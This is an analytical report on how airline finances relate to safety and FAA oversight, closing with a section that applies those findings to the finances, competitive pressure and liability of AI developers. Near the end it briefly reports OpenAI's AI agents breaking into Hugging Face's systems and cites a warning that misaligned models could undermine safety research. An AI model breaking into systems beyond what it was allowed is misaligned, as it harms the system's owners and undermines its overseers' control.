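The theory of profit targets does not by itself predict Madsen's curve. Its usual form predicts that managers who miss a target look for changes and become more willing to take risks, so accidents should become more common below the target. Managers who fear that the airline will not survive may instead avoid anything that could put it out of business.

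### Selling aircraft after an accident

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD found signs of this second reaction in airlines' fleet decisions. They assumed that airlines have goals for safety as well as profit. Research on railways supports the idea that safety goals matter. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* found that US freight railways learned less from their own operations when their accident rates differed from their targets.

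Gaba and Greve combined worldwide records of aircraft sales and purchases with records of hull losses, which are accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Everyone aboard may survive a hull loss, and a passenger can die in an accident after which the aircraft returns to service.

According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, low-profit airlines with better-than-average safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, compared with 29% for high-profit airlines with similar records. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than those with high profits.

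Gaba and Greve conclude that low profits make managers think about survival. A scandal is more likely to ruin a financially weak airline than a rich one, so the weak airline's managers react more strongly to signs that an aircraft model is unsafe. This is the opposite of what one would expect from limited liability, but it fits the argument that managers fear for their jobs.

An airline that is short of money might also sell aircraft to raise cash, especially after an expensive accident. Gaba and Greve's evidence makes this less convincing as a full explanation, because less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell when news coverage of the models in their fleets was at its worst. An airline that only wanted cash would have little reason to sell then, since bad publicity probably lowers the price.

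The same evidence suggests that airlines may have been protecting their reputations as much as their passengers. Passengers can learn that an airline has stopped flying a notorious model, but they cannot see whether its mechanics inspect its aircraft thoroughly. A financially weak airline that wants to keep its customers therefore has more reason to change its fleet than to improve its maintenance. Selling an aircraft may also only transfer the risk to the buyer.

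In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Gaba and Greve accept that safety tends to decline when profits are low. Greve's explanation is that different people make the decisions about aircraft and about cost cuts. Senior managers decide which aircraft to buy and sell, and they know what another crash could do to the airline. People further down have to find savings in their own departments and may not see how much risk a particular cut adds. Greve thinks senior managers may even replace aircraft because they suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has made the airline less safe.

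## Regulators and airlines in financial trouble

Government inspectors might notice how much risk an airline's cuts add even if its managers do not. US regulators collect information about airlines' finances partly for this reason, but they split the work between two offices with different aims.

### Fitness checks

An airline needs two permissions before it can carry passengers. The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), decides whether the airline can operate safely. The Secretary of Transportation's office decides whether it is fit to be in business, and grants a permission called economic authority. According to DOT's *U.S. Air Carriers*, analysts in the Air Carrier Fitness Division check whether a new company's managers have enough experience, whether the company has or can raise the money it needs, and whether it or its owners have a history of safety violations or consumer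 fraud.

A new airline must have enough money to cover its start-up costs plus a quarter of its first year's operating expenses, according to Groff's 2008 report for the NTSB. For an airline with Midland's yearly expenses of $190 million, the operating-expense portion would be $47.5 million, enough to keep flying for three months without revenue.

Economic authority does not expire, but an airline must remain fit to keep it. Groff reports that the division watched new airlines closely for five years and then reviewed them informally, typically every three to four years. An airline's finances can collapse much faster, so the rules also require airlines to report certain events. Under the eCFR's *Data to Support Fitness Determinations* (1992), as in force in June 2026, a "substantial change" includes a Chapter 11 filing, a new chief executive, or a shareholder acquiring 10% of the voting stock.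 If the change substantially alters the basis of the last fitness finding, the airline must submit current evidence of its fitness, including three years of accounts and details of recent accidents.

The listed examples do not include a low profit margin or a missed interest payment, although the list is open-ended. The clearest financial trigger is therefore a bankruptcy filing, which comes late, because the studies of service around bankruptcy found that luggage handling and delays were worst before airlines filed.

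The fitness division also has no inspectors of its own. It exists mainly to protect competition and consumers. During Spirit's final difficulties, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consumer Advisory* (2026) concerned the airline's ability to serve its passengers. The division relies on the FAA to judge an airline's safety, and FAA inspectors rely on the division to verify the airline's finances.

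### An audit of ten airlines

US airlines' finances deteriorated badly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and the big network airlines lost $37.2 billion in about four years. *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005), an audit by DOT's Office of Inspector General, examines whether FAA inspectors kept up with the changes. It covers five network airlines in financial trouble and five growing low-cost airlines.

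The five network airlines had all made record losses and were making similar cuts. Between 2001 and 2003 they shed 9,920 pilots and 12,873 mechanics and closed 42 maintenance facilities. But inspectors increased surveillance only at the three airlines that were in or near bankruptcy. The inspectors did not regard the other two as financially distressed, although the two had lost $4.2 billion in three years.

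Part of the problem was poor information. The FAA's database did not list one airline as bankrupt for six of the seven months it had been in Chapter 11, and it listed another as bankrupt nine months before it filed. The FAA's written guidance listed signs of distress but did not specify when inspectors should start looking for them. Under that guidance, inspectors were to adjust their surveillance only once an airline declared bankruptcy.

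Inspectors were also short of time. The table shows how many of their planned inspections they missed in the 2003 financial year, and how many of the missed inspections were in areas where they had already identified a risk.

| Airline | Planned inspections | Not completed | Of these, in areas of known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 617 | 259 (42%) | 151 |
| Delta | 582 | 234 (40%) | 49 |
| American | 614 | 168 (27%) | 78 |
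| Northwest | 834 | 147 (18%) | 108 |
| US Airways | 894 | 130 (15%) | 130 |
| Total | 3,541 | 938 (26%) | 516 |

These figures somewhat overstate the neglect, because inspectors used special checklists to carry out many unplanned inspections at the three airlines in or near bankruptcy. But the FAA could not easily combine the results with those of its regular inspections to spot trends.

The missed inspections had consequences in at least one case. Inspectors at a financially distressed network airline knew that layoffs and staff turnover might have left unqualified people doing repairs, but they did not finish their planned checks of repairers' qualifications. The following year they found that, for at least ten months, mechanics and the airline's own inspectors at two major facilities had been repairing parts or approving repairs without the necessary qualifications. This is more direct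 evidence of how cost-cutting can weaken maintenance than an accident rate, though it comes from only one airline.

At five of the ten airlines, inspectors said they were reluctant to identify risks because doing so would require more inspections than they could complete in a year. A better financial warning system would not help much if inspectors had this reason to ignore its warnings.

Inspectors also missed risks at airlines that were expanding. Between 2000 and 2003, one low-cost airline enlarged its fleet by 56% and nearly tripled its destinations while its number of mechanics fell 14%. The FAA did not evaluate the effect on maintenance. New aircraft may need less maintenance, so the smaller workforce may have been adequate. But a warning system based only on financial losses would have missed this airline if its growth was profitable.

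The FAA disputed some of the auditors' conclusions but generally accepted their recommendations. The audit assessed the inspectors' work and did not test whether the distressed airlines were more dangerous. The accident record contained little evidence that they were, since no large US passenger airline had had a fatal crash in more than three years. Inspectors did report more ground incidents at one airline during its bankruptcy. At another, they named pilots' stress and fatigue after large pay cuts as a possible factor in a series of incidents.

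The FAA assigned 582 inspectors to 15 large airlines, about 39 per airline, and 495 to the other 112, between four and five per airline. Large airlines have many more flights to inspect, so the difference does not prove that inspectors neglected the small ones, but one inspector's mistake could matter more at a small airline.

### Chalk's Ocean Airways

On 19 December 2005, six months after the audit, a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane lost its right wing shortly after taking off from Miami for Bimini, killing all 20 people on board. The NTSB found that the airline's maintenance programme had failed to identify and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing, and that the FAA had failed to detect and correct the programme's deficiencies.

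Before the crash, during an informal fitness review of Chalk's, a DOT analyst learned from the FAA that the airline had cancelled flights several times for maintenance. It had rebooked the passengers with a Part 135 operator, which the rules prohibit because such an operator has lower authority. The analyst asked the FAA inspector about the airline's safety and maintenance record. After hearing the reply, and because another company might soon buy Chalk's, the analyst postponed a decision and ordered the airline to report future cancellations. The FAA did not change its surveillance.

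Members of the NTSB's board then asked their staff how the FAA oversees airlines in financial difficulty, and Groff wrote his report in response. He concluded that under the FAA's own guidance, Chalk's finances and staff turnover should have led to a change in surveillance before the accident. The FAA's maintenance inspector had also failed to act on repeated signs of problems with the aircraft that crashed. Those signs were a more useful warning than the airline's finances, because an inspector who followed them up could have found the danger without looking at the accounts.

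In a 1972 study, the NTSB described the financial condition of air taxis and commuter airlines as "very closely related" to their level of safety, in contrast to the larger airlines. Groff found the later statistical studies contradictory and concluded that none had produced a financial measure that reliably predicts safety problems. He called the link between finances and safety intuitively plausible but poorly supported by data.

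That judgement seems too negative about whether a link exists, since several studies with reasonable amounts of data found one. But it is fair about whether a profit margin or credit score can identify a dangerous airline. The FAA had already run into this problem when it tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" and gave up because it could not defend the ratings.

Groff also suggested that FAA oversight might weaken the link between financial trouble and accidents. If inspectors watch failing airlines more closely and stop them from cutting too much, researchers will find a smaller effect of financial trouble on accidents. Rose's estimates therefore describe airlines under the oversight they had at the time. A small estimated effect would not show that the FAA could safely stop paying attention to failing airlines.

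### The FAA's decision aid

The FAA's guidance to inspectors distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Stressors are events that put an airline under pressure, such as a new competitor on its main routes. Leading indicators, such as high staff turnover, are signs that the airline may no longer have the resources its operations need. Lagging indicators, such as unpaid bills or a bankruptcy filing, appear only after the airline has run short of those resources.

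In March 2006 the FAA added decision aids, which turn this evidence into scores. For each aspect of an airline's condition, an inspector picks the description that fits best. One item covers three signs of financial instability: putting off discretionary spending such as training, selling assets such as aircraft and spare parts, and losing valuable suppliers.

| What the inspector finds | Score |
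|---|---|
| All three signs | 1–2 |
| Two of the three | 3–5 |
| One of the three | 6–7 |
| None of the three | 8–9 |
| The airline is financially stable | 10 |

The inspector adds up the scores from all the items, and a higher total means lower risk. If the total is high, surveillance doesn't change, but if it is low, the inspector must start a formal process to identify and manage the risks.

If Midland had postponed a training course and sold some spare engines but kept its suppliers, it would score between 3 and 5 on this item. The aid has one clear advantage over a profit margin because it covers postponed training, which is one of the ways a shortage of money is supposed to cause accidents. A margin shows only that managers may have a reason to postpone training.

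The aid also leaves a lot to judgement. An inspector can't tell from the table whether Midland should get a 3 or a 5, or how an airline with none of the three signs differs from a stable one. Selling aircraft lowers the score even if the airline is selling its oldest and least reliable ones, as several bankrupt airlines did. Groff thought the aids were an improvement but that identifying safety problems caused by financial stress was still largely subjective.

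### Republic Airways

Republic Airways, a regional airline that flew on behalf of larger ones, filed for Chapter 11 in 2016. The Hill's *Federal oversight of booming regional airlines lacking, investigation finds* lists the warning signs that the Inspector General thought the FAA should have recognised. Republic's share price had fallen sharply. It was short of pilots, more of its pilots were leaving, and it had cut its schedule. One of its larger partners had also sued it for not completing flights it had contracted to operate.

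The inspectors knew about all of this. *Perspectives on Maintaining Safety and Enhancing Oversight of a Diverse and Complex Aviation Industry* (Hampton, 2018) reports that they attributed many of the signs to a planned merger between the company's subsidiaries and did not think the airline had become riskier. CFO reported that they did not change their surveillance much after the bankruptcy filing because they did not believe bankruptcy made the airline less safe.

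The aid had not solved the problem that the 2005 audit identified. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes Occurring in the Regional Airline Industry* reported that inspectors hesitated to use the aid because they lacked the knowledge or information to evaluate an airline's finances. The aid's scoring instructions did not match the ten characteristics it was meant to cover. The FAA also had no policy for keeping completed forms, so an inspector might be unable to tell whether an airline's condition had changed since the last assessment.

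The FAA accepted all ten of the auditors' recommendations. One was that when an airline's risk score is high, the guidance should recommend adjusting surveillance or require inspectors to record why they did not. This seems sensible, because inspectors can still use their knowledge of the airline but are less likely to dismiss a warning without thinking about it.

It is less clear that the inspectors were wrong about Republic. The auditors showed that the inspectors had overlooked what the FAA's own guidance defines as signs of distress, but not that Republic's maintenance or flying had got worse. No regional airline had suffered a major accident since 2009. Doing little was also more defensible after Republic filed for bankruptcy than before, because service tends to improve in Chapter 11.

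Republic's pilot shortage deserved attention regardless of the airline's finances, because an airline that is losing pilots may have to rely on less experienced ones or ask the rest to fly more. Critics of deregulation worried that financial trouble would make airlines less safe, but at Republic the shortage helped cause the financial trouble. Inspectors who looked only at the airline's accounts could have missed the shortage, which was the more important problem.

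### The current rules

In response to the Inspector General's recommendations, the FAA planned to re-evaluate the aids by August 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Hampton told a House subcommittee that the FAA had promised to carry out all ten recommendations by the end of that year.

The FAA's notice *Evaluation of a Certificate Holder's Management of Significant Changes* (July 2020) updated three decision aids, one each for financial condition, rapid growth or downsizing, and work outside normal hours. It also changed when an airline's principal inspectors must use them. The notice covers both Part 121 and Part 135 airlines, including the small operators on which there is least research.

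The FAA now plans its inspections of passenger airlines under the Safety Assurance System, which is supposed to direct inspectors to the greatest risks. An airline's finances are one of several factors in that planning. Poor finances are not a safety violation, and a bankrupt airline can keep flying as long as it satisfies the FAA and DOT still considers it fit.

### Are finances a useful guide for inspections?

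How much the FAA can gain from financial warnings depends on how much more dangerous distressed airlines are. The following rough calculation uses Rose's basic estimate for small airlines. Suppose 100 small airlines each have 50,000 departures a year. Eighty are healthy and have 3.42 accidents per million departures. The other 20 have margins ten percentage points lower and therefore about 26% more accidents per departure.

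| | 20 distressed airlines | 80 healthy airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents per year | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| Airlines with at least one accident in a year | About 4 | About 13 |
| Accidents per airline per year | 0.215 | 0.171 |

If the FAA put all 20 distressed airlines on a watch list, about 16 of them would have no accident that year, and about three-quarters of all accidents would happen at airlines not on the list. FAA officials would have a hard time defending the list, even though the airlines on it were riskier.

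The 16 should not be counted as false alarms, because accidents are so rare that 14 of the 20 would have none even if distress doubled their risk. A better test is whether an extra inspection prevents more accidents at a distressed airline than at a healthy one. Suppose the FAA can afford extra inspections at 20 airlines, and that these reduce each airline's accident risk by 10%. They would prevent 0.43 accidents a year at the distressed airlines, or 0.34 at 20 healthy ones. Choosing the distressed airlines would therefore prevent one additional accident about every 11 years.

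That benefit is small, but it could cost the FAA little if it was going to carry out the inspections anyway. The benefit would be larger if risk rises steeply close to bankruptcy. If distress doubled the risk, choosing distressed airlines for inspection would prevent one additional accident about every three years. There might be no benefit among the largest airlines, for which Rose's basic estimate was close to zero.

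The calculation also assumes that an inspection reduces risk by the same percentage at every airline. The reduction could be larger at a distressed airline if its problems come from recent cuts that inspectors can find and reverse, or smaller if the airline has no money to fix what they find. Even then, the FAA can stop the airline from flying the aircraft concerned.

A false alarm takes inspectors away from other work, and in 2003 they were already leaving a quarter of their planned inspections undone at the five network airlines. Skipping a check where inspectors had found a specific problem in order to look at an airline with poor accounts would probably make flying more dangerous. A public watch list could also scare away lenders and passengers, leaving the listed airlines with even less money for maintenance.

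Financial information therefore seems most useful for choosing between airlines that otherwise look similar, and for deciding what to inspect. If an airline has laid off mechanics, inspectors can check whether the remaining ones are qualified for their new duties. If it has cut pilots' pay, inspectors can look for fatigue. Inspectors would learn more from early signs of trouble, such as postponed training, than from waiting for a bankruptcy filing.

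The FAA could test this by comparing how many violations its inspectors find per inspection at distressed and healthy airlines. Violations are much more common than accidents, so a few years of records might be enough. To make the comparison fair, the FAA would have to choose some inspections at random, since inspectors who expect to find problems at distressed airlines may look harder there.

### Regulation in other countries

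If strong regulation stops financially distressed airlines from becoming dangerous, the link between finances and accidents should be weaker in countries that have it. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025) argue in *Flying safe* that strict safety standards may prevent airlines in poor financial condition from neglecting safety, which would make any effect of finances harder to find.

International studies do find a link between airlines' profitability and accidents. Khadivar and colleagues report that Fardnia and others (2020) found significantly fewer accidents at more profitable airlines in 1990–2009. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* found the same. But this link could be equally strong everywhere or come mainly from countries with weak regulation.

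*Flying safe* covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. It uses a Poisson model to relate each airline's accidents to the previous year's finances, the qualities of its board and chief executive, and conditions in its home country. Simplified to two influences, the model has this form:

ln(expected accidents) = a + b × finances + c × regulation

Here b is the effect of finances and c is the effect of regulation. The model estimates each separately and assumes that finances have the same proportional effect in every country. To find out whether strong regulation weakens the link, it would need another term, called an interaction:

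ln(expected accidents) = a + b × finances + c × regulation + d × (finances × regulation)

If higher profits reduce accidents, b is negative. A positive d would then mean that profits have less effect on accidents where regulation is stronger. The model in *Flying safe* has no d term, so it cannot show whether regulation has this effect.

Even if financial distress raises accident rates by the same percentage under strong and weak regulation, strong regulation could reduce the harm by keeping the underlying rate low. If airlines in one country have four accidents per million departures and those in another have one, a bad financial year that raises both rates by 10% adds 0.4 accidents per million departures in the first country and 0.1 in the second.

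Khadivar and colleagues found that airlines had better safety records in countries with stronger law enforcement, stricter legal regulation and better air transport infrastructure. But their legal measures describe the country as a whole: court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and whether the legal system comes from English common law. None of them captures how often inspectors visit an airline or how well they do their job. A country with honest courts probably has better aviation inspectors, but it is also likely to be richer.

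The accident counts also seem not to be comparable between countries. Before adjusting for anything else, the years in which airlines had accidents were more likely to come from countries with better scores for the rule of law and corruption. This is probably partly because airlines in those countries fly more, and it may also be because the records there are more complete. The data contain roughly 320 accidents worldwide in 27 years, while the NTSB alone recorded 915 between 1990 and 2007, so most minor accidents must be missing. If the database includes more of the minor accidents from countries that keep good records, those countries will look more dangerous than they are.

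A different bias could make the same countries look safer. Khadivar and colleagues lacked figures for each airline's departures, so they used its revenue to adjust for how much it flew. Where fares are high, an airline can earn the same revenue from fewer flights, and it will have fewer accidents simply because it flies less.

In the raw figures, airlines' finances differed modestly at most between years with accidents and years without. The median net profit margin was higher in accident years (1.2%, compared with 0.9%), the opposite of what one would expect if low profits caused accidents. The average Z-score, which measures how far a company is from bankruptcy, was lower in accident years (3.3, compared with 3.7), a statistically significant difference. Airlines also had fewer short-term assets relative to the bills due soon in those years. These comparisons do not adjust for size, and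 larger airlines have more accidents because they fly more.

The estimated effect of directors' qualifications is much larger. An average of one more qualification per director lowers the logarithm of expected accidents by 1.97, which means about 86% fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation, about half a qualification, implies 65% fewer, whereas an increase of one standard deviation in Rose's margins went with 7.4% fewer. It is hard to believe that directors' qualifications matter so much more than an airline's finances. The estimate may be far too high, because data on boards were available for only 107 airlines, which had accidents in fewer than 100 of the years covered.

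Adding an interaction to the model would probably not settle whether regulation weakens the link, because there are too few accidents. By the rough formula used earlier, a study with 320 accidents would have about a 27% chance of detecting an effect of profit margins as large as Rose's average. If half of those accidents happened in countries with strong regulation and half in countries with weak regulation, the coefficients for the two groups would have to differ by about 4 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For example, if margins had no effect under strong regulation, a margin ten points lower would have to be associated with almost 50% more accidents under weak regulation.

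## What the airline findings suggest about AI developers under financial pressure

The airline studies measured the effect of financial distress in an industry where the FAA had long set and enforced minimum safety standards. No regulator has done the same for companies that develop advanced AI, and at least one of those companies spends more than twice what it earns. None of the airline studies considers AI, so the comparisons between the two industries and the invented examples in this section are this report's own unless attributed to a named author.

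### Losing money is not the same as running out of it

An AI developer can lose money, run short of cash, have large bills coming due, or feel pressure to release a product before its rivals, and any of these can happen without the others.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a stock market filing covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is an operating margin of about −3%, worse than the average for Rose's small airlines in 1981–86. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Operating losses at the third quarter's rate would take more than 60 years to use that up. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic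 would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger, with about $895 billion committed, mostly to computing power and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion would come to about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Revenue had grown 47% in a single quarter, so Anthropic is not in distress, but it could be if growth stopped. An airline that had ordered aircraft for several times its current traffic would be in similar trouble if the extra passengers never came.

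OpenAI is losing far more. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, while its adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Judged by margin, OpenAI's finances appear to have improved, but it had to find more money than before. The two measures would seldom conflict like this at an airline whose revenue changes by a few per cent a year.

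The third large developer, xAI, is harder to assess because it belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue of $7.56 billion for SpaceX's AI segment, but this includes income from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as well as from xAI's Grok models and the social network X. The segment spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in the quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

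| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX's AI segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% | 195% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% | No comparable figure |
| Operating result before adjustments | −$0.6 billion | No comparable figure | Whole of SpaceX: $2.8 billion |

SpaceX's satellite internet business earned $2.4 billion of the group's operating profit, so xAI could lose money for years without running out of cash, as long as SpaceX kept funding it. A study would need to use the segment's margin, because the parent's would hide xAI's losses, and account separately for SpaceX's support.

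Even the first two columns are not fully comparable. Dina notes that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, and the developer's other costs are $90. The developer loses $10 either way, but its margin is −10% if it counts the full $100 and −12.5% if it counts only $80. The OpenAI figures also come from investor documents and people who spoke to reporters, not from a public filing. One of the reports is *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, in The Information.

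Smaller developers can lose much more relative to their size. MiniMax, a Chinese company that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported in its prospectus revenue of about $53 million and an adjusted net loss of about $186 million for the first nine months of 2025. It lost about $3.50 for every dollar of sales. Those figures are now a year old, and the listing brought in new money.

### Pressure to release first

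None of these accounts includes the pressure to beat rivals, which can be as strong for a rich company as for a poor one. Suppose that releasing a model a month early raises a developer's chance of leading the market from 30% to 35%, and that leading the market is worth $500 billion. The early release is then worth $25 billion. If it also adds a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the developer $100 billion, the expected cost is $5 billion, so the developer releases early however much cash it has.

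The Boeing 737 MAX is an aviation example of competitive pressure affecting safety, though it concerns a manufacturer rather than an airline. In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee described heavy pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model and found that cost-cutting and tight schedules had put safety at risk. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing was highly profitable when it developed the aircraft, so a study of profit margins would not have identified the risk.

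Competition can also create ordinary financial pressure. Dina attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Critics of airline deregulation feared something similar, but both companies' revenue was still growing by nearly half each quarter.

### Computing power as the scarce resource

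A developer faces a financing constraint only if it cannot raise money for worthwhile safety work. Anthropic does not seem to face one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI's position is less clear because its operating loss does not show how much cash it has or could still raise.

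Computing power may be a tighter limit than money. Developers need the same chips to train new models, serve customers and test whether a model is safe. Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to buying computing power at short notice, which it says is significantly more expensive than buying it under multi-year contracts.

In Savage's formula for airlines, a company spends on safety until a further gain costs as much as it saves. If AI developers behave the same way, a developer will pay for a week of testing that costs $10 million in computing power and prevents $15 million in expected losses. If the price of computing doubles, the same week costs $20 million and the developer will skip it, even with billions in the bank. By raising that price, a chip shortage could therefore reduce safety work even at companies that show no sign of financial distress.

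Some staff have described such a shortage. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. This is one manager's account of his own budget, and most managers want more, but OpenAI had publicly promised his team the resource he said was short.

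### Do developers cut safety work?

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. It cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true. Shorter testing does not always make a model less safe, just as the longer intervals between engine overhauls that Kennet studied do not always make flying less safe. Kennet could check the effect of longer intervals against records of engine failures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models.

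More recent complaints about OpenAI concern its culture and methods more than its budget. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for its major releases, resigned in October 2026. He criticized "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this approach guarantees periodic failures and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

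*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, who say the company was punishing them for being outspoken. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. If the researchers are right, other employees may be less willing to report problems, which would make OpenAI less safe and harder to study. But neither dispute is evidence that a lack of money reduced safety work.

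The companies' safety policies refer more directly to rivals. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with those conditions, one developer's safety requirements can depend on another's, whereas an airline must meet the FAA's minimum whatever its rivals do.

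Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. Its original version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, in words quoted by *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build its successors. Anthropic has $146.6 billion available, so an immediate shortage of cash would not explain a refusal to pause. Its future commitments could still make a pause harder, because it would have to keep paying for data centres while training was on hold.

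Spending figures alone would not show whether developers are cutting corners, because the cost of safety work could fall while safety either improved or worsened. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. That could make safety research cheaper and more plentiful, but it could also make it less reliable, since Anthropic warns that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine it.

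### When the harm is larger than the company

The limited liability effect may differ most between the two industries. It should normally matter at an airline only near bankruptcy, but it could matter at even the most successful AI developer, because the worst harm from an advanced AI system might exceed the company's value.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. The table applies his argument to an AI developer considering a hypothetical precaution that costs $2 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster. It assumes that the developer has no insurance and that courts would make it pay for as much of the harm as it could.

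| Value of the owners' stake | Cost of the disaster | Expected harm | Owners' expected loss | Will the owners pay for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $1 trillion | $50 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion | Yes, but they would refuse if it cost more than $10 billion |

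The second developer is in the same position as Midland before bankruptcy, although it may be solvent. The very valuable developer in the last row has reason to pay for some precautions but ignores 98% of the expected harm. Raising more money would improve the second developer's incentives but hardly change those of the developer in the last row.

A high share price also does not mean that victims would receive compensation. Axios wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic might go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but most of that value would reflect profits that investors expect. Those expectations would collapse after a disaster. Victims could claim only what was left, and suppliers with long contracts might claim part of it too.

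For airlines, insurance premiums that rise with risk can offset limited liability. AI developers may not face such premiums for the largest harms, because insurers may be unable to cover them. Anthropic states in its filing that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes one way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster left it unable to. Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster for which nobody could collect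 damages. The disaster's expected cost is $100 million. Only one careless developer in ten would end up in court, so a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to each $10 million case to make developers take that cost into account. But courts would have little evidence for estimating the chance of disaster. If it were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the right addition would be $100 million.

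Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as the model instead. He proposes making developers liable for catastrophic losses up to a cap, without proof of fault, and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers, somewhat as FAA inspectors watch airlines. The cap would make insurance easier to buy, but owners would not take harm above it into account, which is the problem in the last row of the table.

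Limited liability affects safety only if the people in charge care mainly about shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its owners' financial interests against those of the people it affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial interest in the company, that can elect a majority of its board. A director who gains nothing from the $2 billion saving has less reason to want it. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust offers much protection. He regards it as a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

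The argument also applies less to the most extreme disasters, because limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts but not from dying in a disaster the company causes. In a catastrophe that threatened everyone, owners would have as much to lose as anyone else, and carelessness would more likely come from optimism about the risk or from a belief that a rival would take the same risk anyway. Limited liability matters most for harms that would bankrupt a developer many times over but leave its owners physically unhurt.

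### Reputation among AI customers

An airline with little chance of surviving has little future profit to protect. AI developers depend on future profit even more than airlines do, since OpenAI is losing money and Anthropic's profit is small compared with its commitments. This should make them protect their reputations, as long as they expect to survive and customers would leave an unsafe developer.

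Customers seem to switch developers quickly when one has a better model. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. It is less clear that customers react to safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's revenue still grew by almost 50% that quarter. It might have grown faster without the break-in, so this one incident is weak evidence that customers ignored it. Even with 13 crashes, Borenstein and Zimmerman could not measure passengers' reaction precisely.

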